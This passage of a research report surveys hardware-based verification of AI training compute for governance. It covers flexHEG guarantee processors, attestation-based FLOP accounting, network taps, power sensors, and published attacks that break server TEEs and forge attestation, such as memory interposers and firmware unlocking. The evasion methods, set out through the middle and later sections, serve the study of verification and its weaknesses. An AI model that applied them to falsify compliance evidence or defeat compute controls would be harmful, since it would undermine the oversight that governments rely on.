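| The server's management module | Easy to replace, with little effect on performance | Sits off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily give it false readings |
| A processor already on the GPU, with new firmware | Needs no new hardware | Outsiders would struggle to check firmware on a proprietary chip |

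### What the processor could see

Depending on where it sits, the guarantee processor could read the AI chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. To hide something, an owner would have to falsify all the available sources consistently. If the AI chip's own reports could not be trusted, the guarantee processor could redo a random part of each calculation and compare the answers.

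The next problem is how to decide from these readings whether a job is permitted. The guarantee processor could save detailed logs for human auditors, but the logs might reveal the developer's secrets. It could instead guess the type of work from patterns in the readings, though a developer might adjust a forbidden job until it looked permitted.

Petrie and Aarne think the most promising option is for the developer's software to declare each operation as the chip performs it, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers and sending the result to another chip. The guarantee processor would check samples of these declarations and build a record of how the model was made. Software could use this record to work out how many operations went into the model or whether the developer used reinforcement learning. The record would grow by about a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips, so the guarantee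 processors would have to summarise it together.

Even perfect readings would leave some questions unanswered. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of an AI system that searches software for weaknesses. The chip does the same computation whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

### Changing the rules

FlexHEG is programmable because nobody can predict which rules governments will want in ten years. A fixed limit on computation could become outdated, for instance, if developers learned to train dangerous models with much less. With flexHEG, governments could add a rule that a model must pass certain safety tests before anyone can copy its weights off the chips.

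The guarantee processor would accept new rules only with enough valid signatures. The designers could give signing power to the owner alone, one government or a group of states, a choice that is as much political as technical. With five states, for example, the guarantee processor might require signatures from any four. Petrie and Aarne suggest that small adjustments could need fewer signatures than replacing the rules completely. An update could also change the list of signatories or the number required.

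An owner who disliked a new rule might refuse to install it. This would matter little if the device only reported on its work, since each report would identify the rules the device had applied. For enforcement, the guarantee processor could require a new usage licence every few months, with each licence specifying the oldest version of the rules still permitted. An owner with a three-month licence could then delay a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but make more work for operators, and Dalrymple's ten-minute updates would need a constant feed of signed messages.

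Owners might fear that the signatories would keep tightening the rules, so Petrie and colleagues suggest letting every chip return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a cap on the number of chips that can work together. But nobody could then repair a security flaw in this minimal version without the owner's cooperation.

### A worked example

Suppose the Singapore company's 10,000 chips all had flexHEG, and a developer rented them to train a model under a limit of 10^25 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips would perform 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP in ten days at full speed, which is just under the limit. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method the developer could use to prove to the foreign government that the training stayed under the limit, without revealing anything about the model.

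First, the operator turns every chip off long enough to clear any data left from earlier work. When the chips restart, each guarantee processor creates a new identifier for itself and sets its count to zero. The guarantee processors then exchange encryption keys so that chips outside the declared group cannot read the data.

During training, each guarantee processor counts the FLOP that its AI chip performs. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its log, which lists every contributing chip and the latest known count for each. The receiving guarantee processor adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for any chip that appears in both.

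The guarantee processors keep a list of each chip's operations because a single running total would count some work twice. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A then added its own 2,000 operations again, it would get 5,000. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Even with a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes, while the chips typically send each other gigabytes of data.

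When training ends, the log attached to the finished weights covers all the chips whose work could have influenced them. A guarantee processor adds up the counts and signs a statement that the model with a particular hash was trained with fewer than 10^25 FLOP. The government checks the signature without seeing the weights, the training data, the model's design or even the exact total.

The developer could try to cheat by training a model up to the limit, saving it and loading it into a new session disguised as training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processors record the hash and size of all data from outside. An auditor could inspect samples of the data to confirm that people wrote it. Alternatively, the system could accept only data older than a certain age. If each session had a limit of 10^26 FLOP and all incoming data had to be at least three months old, a developer would need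 ten sessions and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

The signed statement covers only one model, and the government also wants to know that nobody used the same chips to train a larger one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding up the signed records of every job and comparing the total with the data centre's full capacity. If the records accounted for all 10,000 chips over the whole ten days, no capacity would be left for a hidden run. Commercial attestation cannot rule out such a run. However, the method assumes that each guarantee processor can accurately count its own chip's work, and it does not cover chips without flexHEG.

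### What exists in 2026

Most of this has not been built. In April 2026, Ansari put flexHEG at level 2 or 3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also warns that a design with one guarantee processor has a single point of failure, and finds no published work on how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic.

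Engineers have built or started building some parts of this hardware. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a demonstration device made from ordinary components for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI chip. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use in fine detail, but give no test results.

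The designers had hoped for more. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo from the same month as the first detailed design, set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the separate components between levels 2 and 6 and set a target of at least level 7 for all of them. Ansari's rating suggests that the field missed this target for the complete system.

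The known funding is modest. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round devoted to the technology, funded by the Future of Life Institute and the technology entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Blake Borgeson. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Security Layers Project* records $778,000 from this round for a project at the company Earendil. Longterm Wiki also lists $500,000 from Tallinn for prototypes at another company, Saturn Data. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invites work on a wider range of governance hardware, which could become flexible over time.

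The grants to Earendil and Saturn Data add up to about $1.3 million. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major outside effort to develop a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts total more than 50 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts into one system.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expects early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. Its main stated uncertainty is how easily engineers could fit flexHEG into modern servers at short notice. It is also unclear how often technicians would need to open the enclosures, and whether the guarantee processor could check operations at the speed of a real training run.

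The designers have given up some of their original aims, at least for early versions. The 2024 memo presented flexHEG as a way to avoid chip registries, location tracking and human inspections, because each device would enforce the rules by itself. By April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, had concluded that this would require nearly flawless devices and rules precise enough for a chip to apply. It expects governments to need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

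According to the paper, early devices also probably could not permanently rule out certain future policies, as Dalrymple wanted them to. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" exactly, in firmware that nobody could correct later. Without permanent limits, the owner's protection against surveillance would depend partly on whoever could approve updates.

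## The case for combining the routes or checking from outside the chip

Commercial attestation is already on sale but leaves gaps, and nobody has yet built the complete flexHEG device that might fill them. Some researchers therefore propose that governments start with commercial attestation, write their own needs into its standards, and add dedicated hardware as it matures. Others doubt that rival states could ever trust features inside an AI chip, and would rely mainly on checks from outside it.

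### Starting with what companies already sell

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) argues that a data centre's operator should be able to prove to outsiders how the site is set up and what it is running. Attestation today covers individual devices, such as a GPU or a network chip. Aarne would link their reports to cover the whole data centre, and add tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. Companies could first use the system to win customers' trust and show regulators that they meet security rules. Later, states could use it to check on one another, for example by confirming that a model runs with agreed safeguards.

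Standards come early in this plan because governments cannot require something, or sign an agreement with each other about it, until someone has defined it precisely.

Other proposals put simpler measures before on-chip features. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with a registry of chips, then adds ownership tracking and random audits, and finally on-chip features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that inspectors can often substitute for immature technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

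### What a standard would have to add

Ruiloba Portilla, whom Aarne mentored, worked out what a verifier would need beyond ordinary confidential computing. Both sides would have to approve the checking software, and the servers would have to produce reliable records of their work. An approved program inside a TEE would then read those records and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as a total.

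The records are the hardest part. Every server could run in a TEE and attest that its logging software captures everything, but this would be expensive. Or ordinary servers could keep the logs, and a small cluster with TEEs could re-run a random sample of the jobs. If the results matched the logs, the verifier would accept the rest with some statistical confidence, though the sample might miss rare cheating.

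Ruiloba Portilla compared these needs with 84 existing standards and found several gaps:

| Requirement | Why a verifier needs it | What existing standards cover |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation while a job runs | Software can change after start-up | Patchy, since many systems attest only at launch |
| Control software that an administrator cannot override | The owner could otherwise switch off the logging | Partly, through standards for isolating virtual machines |
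| Protected input and output | Someone could alter data on its way into or out of the TEE | No common standard for the link between a CPU's TEE and GPU memory |
| Tamper-evident logs | Auditors need to check past work | No standard for activity logs inside TEEs |
| Rules for sampling and re-running jobs | Both sides must agree how many checks are enough | None |

AI tools found the standards and helped to assess them, so the survey is only a rough guide. It rates just 14% of the standards as applicable to GPUs. Nvidia already sells protection for GPUs, including an encrypted link to the CPU, so GPUs mostly lack a common standard that other makers would follow too. The survey may also overrate virtual machines, since isolating one job does not reveal a second job running beside it.

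A standard could make missing records easier to notice. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that each chip could sign a certificate for every job and keep a count of its certificates in protected storage. If the chip's count was 100 and the owner produced only 90 certificates, the verifier would know ten were missing. This would require firmware that the owner could not replace or disable. The verifier would still depend on the chipmaker's keys and would learn nothing about chips the owner had never declared.

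Standards bodies are working on data-centre security now, so governments can still add these requirements. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on a framework for AI data-centre standards, on data centres that can withstand attacks by states, and on combining TEEs with attestation by several parties. A draft NIST publication analyses the threats that will shape its guidelines, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. The European body ETSI has published requirements for protecting models, data and workloads on AI platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends building on NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems until an AI-specific standard exists. These efforts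 mainly aim to protect data centres from attackers, so requirements for evidence that stays reliable even if a data centre's owner tries to falsify it would have to be added.

### Whether a weak standard would improve

Belfield expects early rules to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware, provides a small example. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes how the group launched a scheme in 2023 for outside reviewers to audit hardware and firmware. The scheme did not specify what manufacturers should build, so in January 2026 the group added security requirements for each kind of device. But buyers wanted those devices to be secure, whereas a chip's owner has less reason to welcome a standard that makes its own activity easier to inspect.

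The risk of lock-in comes mostly from the chips. Engineers can update a log format or an audit program, and auditors can apply what they have learned to new equipment, but a hardware flaw is usually permanent once a chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government that had approved those chips would face heavy pressure to accept the flaw.

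The wording of a standard could also lock in a supplier. Ruiloba Portilla warns that naming particular vendors' technology would distort the market, while accepting every vendor's version could mean accepting unequal security. Nvidia supports confidential computing only on specific tested combinations of hardware and firmware, and its *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that these combinations change quickly. A standard would probably be safer if it specified the evidence a data centre must produce and set a date after which older chips no longer qualify. An early standard could then ease the move to better hardware, but only if governments were willing to enforce that date.

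### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose that states should not depend on any single technology. They consider rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier has to confirm that the declared work is accurate and permitted, and that there is no large undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. They describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

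| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Reports and logs from the chips | The verifier has to trust the chips and their makers |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or servers | Full coverage would require changes to the fastest links |
| Physical sensors | Readings such as power use, combined with re-runs of sampled jobs | The readings give only a rough estimate of computation |
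| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report violations | A small, loyal group might keep a secret |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what employees say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six. The layers that rely on people need the least new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and anyone working on a project that size might reveal a violation. That protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

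Baker and colleagues accept that on-chip features could give the most precise evidence, because these have direct access to the code and data. But they note that the same chip would do the work and check it, that its makers may be untrustworthy, and that its flaws may be permanent. They would use simpler methods first and perhaps strengthen the chips later, which is nearly the reverse of the staged position's order. They also class flexHEG as a kind of network tap when it sits beside the AI chip, so some purpose-built hardware counts as an outside check.

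### What the outside checks observe

A network tap copies data as it passes along a link. In an AI data centre, it could record a random sample of the traffic, including the instructions sent to the chips. The verifier could then compare the sample with the declared job. Both sides could examine the tap's design and replace a faulty tap without replacing the AI chips.

Designers of taps have the same choice as designers of flexHEG. They can monitor the fastest links, which are hard to reach, or the slower network links, which reveal less of the computation. Even on the slower links, the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from samples of this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

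Taps also conflict with confidential computing, because they cannot read encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving confidential computing off in normal operation and testing it on a small fraction of the hardware, while Aarne wants to extend it across the data centre. A standard that required encryption everywhere could make taps harder to add later, unless it also specified how a verifier could access the data.

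Partial re-running tests whether a declared job produced the declared result. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them on chips it trusts, and checks whether this produces the second one. This guards against a compromised chip signing a false record, because the verifier does not rely on the signature.

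A developer could still try to fake the records, for example with code that appears to train the model but actually copies in finished weights hidden in the training data. Random starting weights and a random data order make this harder. But the order cannot be random when the model generates its training data as it goes, as in some reinforcement learning. Re-running also cannot detect jobs that the developer did not declare.

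Power sensors address the problem of undeclared jobs. A meter on the supply cable shows when a chip is active without relying on the chip's own reports, so false firmware cannot simply change the reading. The verifier can then check whether the declared jobs explain all that activity. However, a busy chip may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, which makes this check difficult.

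Suppose the Singapore company declares jobs totalling 4.32 × 10^24 FLOP over ten days. Its 10,000 chips could in theory perform twice that. If the government assumes that training software reaches half the theoretical speed, a common figure, the declared jobs account for all the chips' time. But if the company's engineers have secretly reached 60%, they can finish the declared work with a sixth of the time to spare. They could use that time for 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP of hidden work every ten days and pass the strict treaty threshold of 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days.

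More detailed readings might reveal the faster software, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use could reliably identify a job that a state was trying to disguise. They think limiting the connections between groups of chips is more promising. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, which would be fast enough to send users their answers but too slow for the group to join a large training run.

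### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes furthest in favoring outside checks. It recommends that researchers give up on processors that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

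In Cankaya's design, a tap sits on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record their traffic. The tap turns the traffic into hashes and sends them to the verifier through a glass splitter, which gives the owner an identical copy. The owner keeps the original data and recalculates the hashes to make sure the tap is sending nothing else.

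Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The owner feeds the data into a guarded, isolated room in its own data centre. The room holds three small computer clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and re-runs the job. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

The random sample can be small. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many chips the owner has. This assumes that a check never misses a false record. The two sides would also need a way to tell cheating from computer error.

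### Where the trust goes

Cankaya's design removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, but it still requires trust in other equipment. The verifier has to know that all traffic passes through the tap, so guards, cameras and inspections must show that nobody has bypassed it. Sensors and shielding must stop the owner from smuggling data out by radio or through the power cables. The owner has to allow a rival-built computer to process its secret models, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

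Much of this equipment is easier to check than an AI chip. The splitter is fused glass, with no circuits that could hide a backdoor, and each side can build its own computers. Securing whole buildings and the installation work is harder. Cankaya has not settled how to install the taps safely or power them. The six layers also overlap, since taps and sensors may both depend on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data.

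Outside checks need development too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but one scheme it describes would need both simple purpose-built monitors and a data centre that all sides had verified. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress.

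Hidden data centres remain a problem even if every device works. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the version of Cankaya's draft on the forum LessWrong, objected that the two sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed but left the problem out of the design. If the Singapore company moved 1,000 chips to a secret site, the taps and meters in its declared data centre would not detect them. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. They also suggest building chips that need usage licences, which would mean relying partly on the chip again.

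## Whether either route holds against the chip's owner

A chip that supplies evidence to a government usually sits in a building owned by the company or state under suspicion. The owner can open the server, swap its parts and load any software. Whether the evidence stays reliable depends on the owner's skill and fear of discovery.

### Which attackers each design assumes

Nvidia designed its confidential computing mode to withstand a hostile operator with full control of the server's software. According to Gu and colleagues, the company assumes that an attacker may control the hypervisor, intercept data between the CPU and the GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, or remove the GPU from the server. The mode isn't meant to stop someone from opening the chip's package and probing the wiring inside, which would quite likely destroy the chip. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will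 keep running, since whoever controls a server can always shut it down. A cloud operator who might read a customer's files but wouldn't tamper with the hardware is well within what the mode is designed to withstand.

A smuggler, by contrast, wants the chip to keep working in a country where it shouldn't be, and a feature that keeps customers' data private does little to prevent that. A limit on the chip's performance might prevent it, but owners have removed such limits before. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), presented at a hackers' conference in September 2026, describes a way to restore the full computing power and 64 gigabytes of memory of the CMP 170HX, Nvidia's restricted version of its A100 chip for cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia had imposed the limits in firmware, not in the silicon. The A100 predates the on-chip root of trust that Nvidia introduced with the H100, so newer chips may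 be harder to unlock. Still, usage licences added through a firmware update might be removed in a similar way.

Petrie and Aarne consider more powerful owners. A company that broke a domestic rule would probably rely on a few trusted employees, who could alter a small number of chips and report them lost if inspectors asked to see them. But larger conspiracies happen. Dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the company's scheme to cheat on emissions tests.

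A state that secretly broke a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the hardware's protections. If it had helped design the hardware, it might also have planted a weakness. A state that openly abandoned the treaty would no longer need to hide its efforts, and could assign thousands of experts to find a method that worked on every chip it owned.

Vendors' threat models, their statements of which attackers a product should stop, leave out most of this. Intel and AMD exclude attacks that use a device to tap a server's memory wiring, though a company with a modest laboratory could build such a device. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its products could withstand sophisticated physical tampering either. Researchers who build on these products often accept the same limits. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of large AI models, assumes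 that the H100's hardware is trustworthy and excludes attackers who tap the memory or physically swap the GPUs. A cloud customer might accept those exclusions, but a government that suspects the owner would want to know if the owner had done either.

FlexHEG is designed with states in mind. It is meant to make cheating not worth it for most owners in most circumstances, rather than to guarantee perfect security. Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would add to the risk of discovery.

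### How researchers broke server TEEs

Most of the recent attacks target the CPU, but they also matter for the GPU because a protected virtual machine on the CPU sets up the GPU and checks its report. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

The CPU keeps most of its data in separate memory modules. The data are encrypted, but anyone who opens the case can reach the wires that carry them. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers could detect whether someone had altered the data or put back an old copy, but it covered only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that chipmakers dropped these checks when they extended the protection to as much as a terabyte on servers. The chipmakers also adopted a form of encryption that gives the same result whenever the same data are written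 to the same place, so an observer can recognise repeated values.

Researchers exploit these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the CPU and a memory module. WireTap and Battering RAM, the first of the recent attacks, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes with equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

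Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and disclosed the result in October 2025. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. They used it on fully updated Intel servers with Intel's highest trust rating and extracted the key that certifies attestation reports. They could then sign a report for any program on any computer, with or without a TEE.

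They also got past Nvidia's check without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. They took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. A remote customer would have seen valid reports for both the CPU and the GPU while the work ran on an unprotected machine.

The next physical attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), was cheaper still. It uses an interposer that costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. The interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the CPU keeps using old data. Encryption cannot reveal this, because the old data still decrypt correctly. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and they were easier to notice because they had to slow the memory down. This one runs at full speed, and *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker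 News, 2026) reports that it is the first to interfere actively with DDR5.

On Intel servers, De Meulemeester and colleagues read a protected machine's memory without leaving any sign of tampering. They also gave their own program the measurement of a trusted program, so it passed attestation. Intel offers a stricter memory setting that stops an attacker from tampering with someone else's protected machine, but attackers can still forge the measurement of a machine they own. The setting is therefore much more useful to a customer worried about a prying operator than to a government worried about a dishonest owner.

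Some attacks need only software, not physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's server TEE that lets a malicious hypervisor read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. As the title suggests, an owner with the seed could make a machine look updated when it was not.

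### How the vendors replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. For the same reason, AMD plans no mitigations for the attack described in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) or for another memory attack, described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

AMD has sometimes gone further than its threat model requires. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers a different physical attack that the company also considers out of scope, but AMD still released mitigations in December 2025. Part of the reason may be that updates can fix some weaknesses but not others. Intel has indicated that updating the processor's microcode cannot fix its memory encryption, so that weakness will probably last as long as the hardware.

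For ordinary cloud customers, the vendors' position is fairly reasonable. The Ritual engineer's essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, so an outsider with an interposer would struggle to get near a server. In governance, however, the potential attacker is the chip's owner, who employs the guards.

The remedies that Chuang and colleagues describe have the same limitation. Some blockchain projects now check that a TEE is in a reputable cloud company's building, or accept only CPUs they know are in secure places. Intel has also published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular CPU. The Singapore company could sign such a statement for each of its servers, but the foreign government already knows who controls them and needs evidence that the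 company has not tampered with them.

A government could get some of that evidence in other ways. Inspectors could fit the servers with seals and cameras, and random visits would make it risky to attach an interposer. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining TEEs with tamper evidence, independent sensors and intelligence work while more trustworthy hardware is being developed. These measures would work less well against a state, which could more easily control inspectors' access and would have more ways to tamper between visits.

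### Why one stolen key matters more in governance

A dishonest cloud provider that extracts a server's attestation key could steal the scans a hospital processes on that server. That would be serious, but the hospital could take its next job to another provider. A government that relies on attestation can't switch in the same way, because it needs to check the chips the suspect owns. The owner's aim would also be to deceive the government rather than to learn a secret, and one extracted key can sign as many false statements as the owner likes.

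The Singapore company's 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each. The GPUs' reports cover their firmware but not the AI model they run, so the company would need to falsify only the CPU's report on the software. If the government accepted a report from any certified Intel CPU, the company could use one stolen key to sign false reports for all 1,250 servers.

A careful government would keep a list of CPUs and demand a report from each. To cheat, the company would then need a key from every server. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the DDR5 attack takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, one technician could get through 1,250 servers in about 313 hours, or eight working weeks. A list would therefore make cheating harder, though perhaps not hard enough. A software-only attack could be faster, since nobody would have to open the servers.

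The government might not discover the theft, because a forged report carries a valid signature. If it did, it would have to doubt every earlier report from the same CPU. Gloria Z, who is otherwise optimistic about TEEs, calls this kind of key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state under a treaty.

An owner might evade checks without stealing a key, by keeping a few genuine servers to answer the verifier while others did the real work. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of the protocol that links an attestation to an encrypted internet connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of making this link, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection. A user could check a genuine server and then send data to a compromised one. The flaw affects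 the system that Meta uses for private AI in WhatsApp.

Stolen keys are less useful against enforcement. If each chip needed a usage licence to run, the owner would have to defeat that mechanism on every chip it wanted to run without one. Petrie and Aarne point out that this might mean modifying thousands or millions of devices, whereas a thief might need to compromise only one to steal a model.

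### What sealed hardware has achieved so far

FlexHEG's secure enclosure would block the interposer attacks on anything inside it, because an attacker would first have to get through the enclosure. In the Interlock design, the evidence would also come from the guarantee processor rather than the server's CPU, where researchers have found most of the flaws. Both advantages depend on how well the enclosure works.

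The closest existing products are hardware security modules, sealed devices that banks and other organisations use to protect cryptographic keys. The American standard FIPS 140 rates their defences. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, only four devices on sale had its highest rating, level 4, and they came from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. The manufacturers reveal little about how the defences work, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the devices are strong or just poorly understood.

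Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they could not estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because a state freeing 10,000 chips would spend $1 billion if each enclosure cost $100,000 to open, but only $10 million if each cost $1,000.

Reporting needs only a tamper-evident enclosure, and some methods could come from nuclear monitoring, where inspectors already use seals and round-the-clock cameras. People have defeated some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne expect that an owner would struggle to do this across much of a data centre without being discovered. A device could also send a regular signal that all is well, and inspectors could examine any device that stopped sending it.

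A tamper-responsive enclosure has to act during the attack, so its sensors need constant power. Petrie and Aarne also describe a battery-free alternative, in which the device would calculate its secret key from the electrical properties of the mesh in the enclosure's wall. Drilling through the mesh would destroy the key. But reading the key might take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

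This design has another weakness when used for enforcement. To stop a damaged device from working, the key must unlock something the AI chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. An owner could then use one unlocked copy on every chip, and a single employee of the chipmaker could leak that copy.

FlexHEG devices could share other secrets. To save time, each device would encrypt its outgoing data with a single key and give that key to every device it sends to. Someone who broke into one device could use the keys inside to read messages from its neighbours or forge messages in their names. Petrie and Aarne suggest occasionally signing messages with a private key to limit the forgery.

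Nobody has built a complete flexHEG device, so there are no published attacks on one. Researchers found the flaws in commercial TEEs because they could buy the servers, take them apart and study them for years. A design with no known failures might be stronger than Intel's or have flaws that are just as bad. Designers can at least learn from the published attacks on TEEs which shortcuts to avoid, and Gloria Z argues that the problems with TEEs are "numerous and fixable".

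### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Hardware security modules are a limited guide for another reason, which is that they do not have to carry away an AI chip's heat.

Engineers could put the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, but the layer would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. They could instead put the cooling plate inside the enclosure, but air or liquid would then have to pass through the wall. With air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. Radio sensors would detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside. Nvidia's NVL72 racks already need liquid cooling, so a design that works only with air would exclude them.

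Spare chips inside the enclosure could reduce the need for repairs, depending on how the chips are connected. In an NVL72, the GPUs communicate through central switches, so a spare could take over from a failed GPU fairly easily. Google connects its own AI chips in a grid, where a single failure disrupts the routes between the others.

A destructive enclosure also has to avoid false alarms. If one enclosure in a thousand went off by mistake each year, the Singapore company would lose ten working chips a year. Less sensitive sensors would reduce those losses but might miss a careful attacker.

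Petrie and Aarne guess that the whole system could add roughly 1% to 2% to costs in typical scenarios before it became a significant burden. They would allow about 5% if regulations required the system, and 20% if it had high-level support. These are targets for a future design, and nobody yet knows whether an enclosure strong enough to resist a state would meet them.

### Who can check the chip itself

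Strong tamper protection does little good if the manufacturer built in a way around it. A verifier who doubts Nvidia has few ways to check. Most of the code for its confidential computing system is closed, and Gu and colleagues found that a talk about the system and Nvidia's patents identify different processors inside the GPU as the one that produces the attestation report.

The CPU side is not fully open either. The security firm CENSUS tested Intel's TEE with an H100 on Google's cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* reports that attestation and isolation worked as intended, but that the source code of the attested firmware was unavailable. The verifier could confirm that the expected firmware had loaded but could not read the code to check what it did.

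Another problem is trust in the vendors that create and certify the keys, which Gloria Z considers one of the hardest problems for TEEs, with no settled solution. The Ritual engineer speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of every CPU they ship. If so, a government might be able to compel them to hand those secrets over. The United States can already demand some kinds of records with letters that forbid the recipient to mention them, and it issued more than 11,000 of these in 2023. There is no public evidence that it has ever obtained a CPU's keys this way, but a rival state would have to consider the possibility and could not rule it out by testing the chips.

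FlexHEG's designers want to avoid this by publishing the guarantee processor's design. Gloria Z lists OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as existing open designs for security chips, and notes that some commercial products, such as Chromebooks, already include open designs. But an open guarantee processor would still sit beside a closed AI chip. Unless all the AI chip's traffic passed through the guarantee processor, the verifier would have to trust some of the chip's own readings.

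Auditors could scan finished chips to check that the factory followed the design, but they would have to match images of the circuits to the code that specifies what the circuits should do. Baker and colleagues list this matching as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, a manufacturer might get away with a small change that appears in a scan but that nobody recognises.

Petrie and Aarne suggest making the check easier with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. An FPGA has a repeating structure, so an irregularity should be easier to spot. Both sides could inspect the configuration before loading it. They could also vary the layout between devices without changing what the circuits do, so a saboteur in the factory would not know where to put a backdoor.

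### The hardware that is still missing

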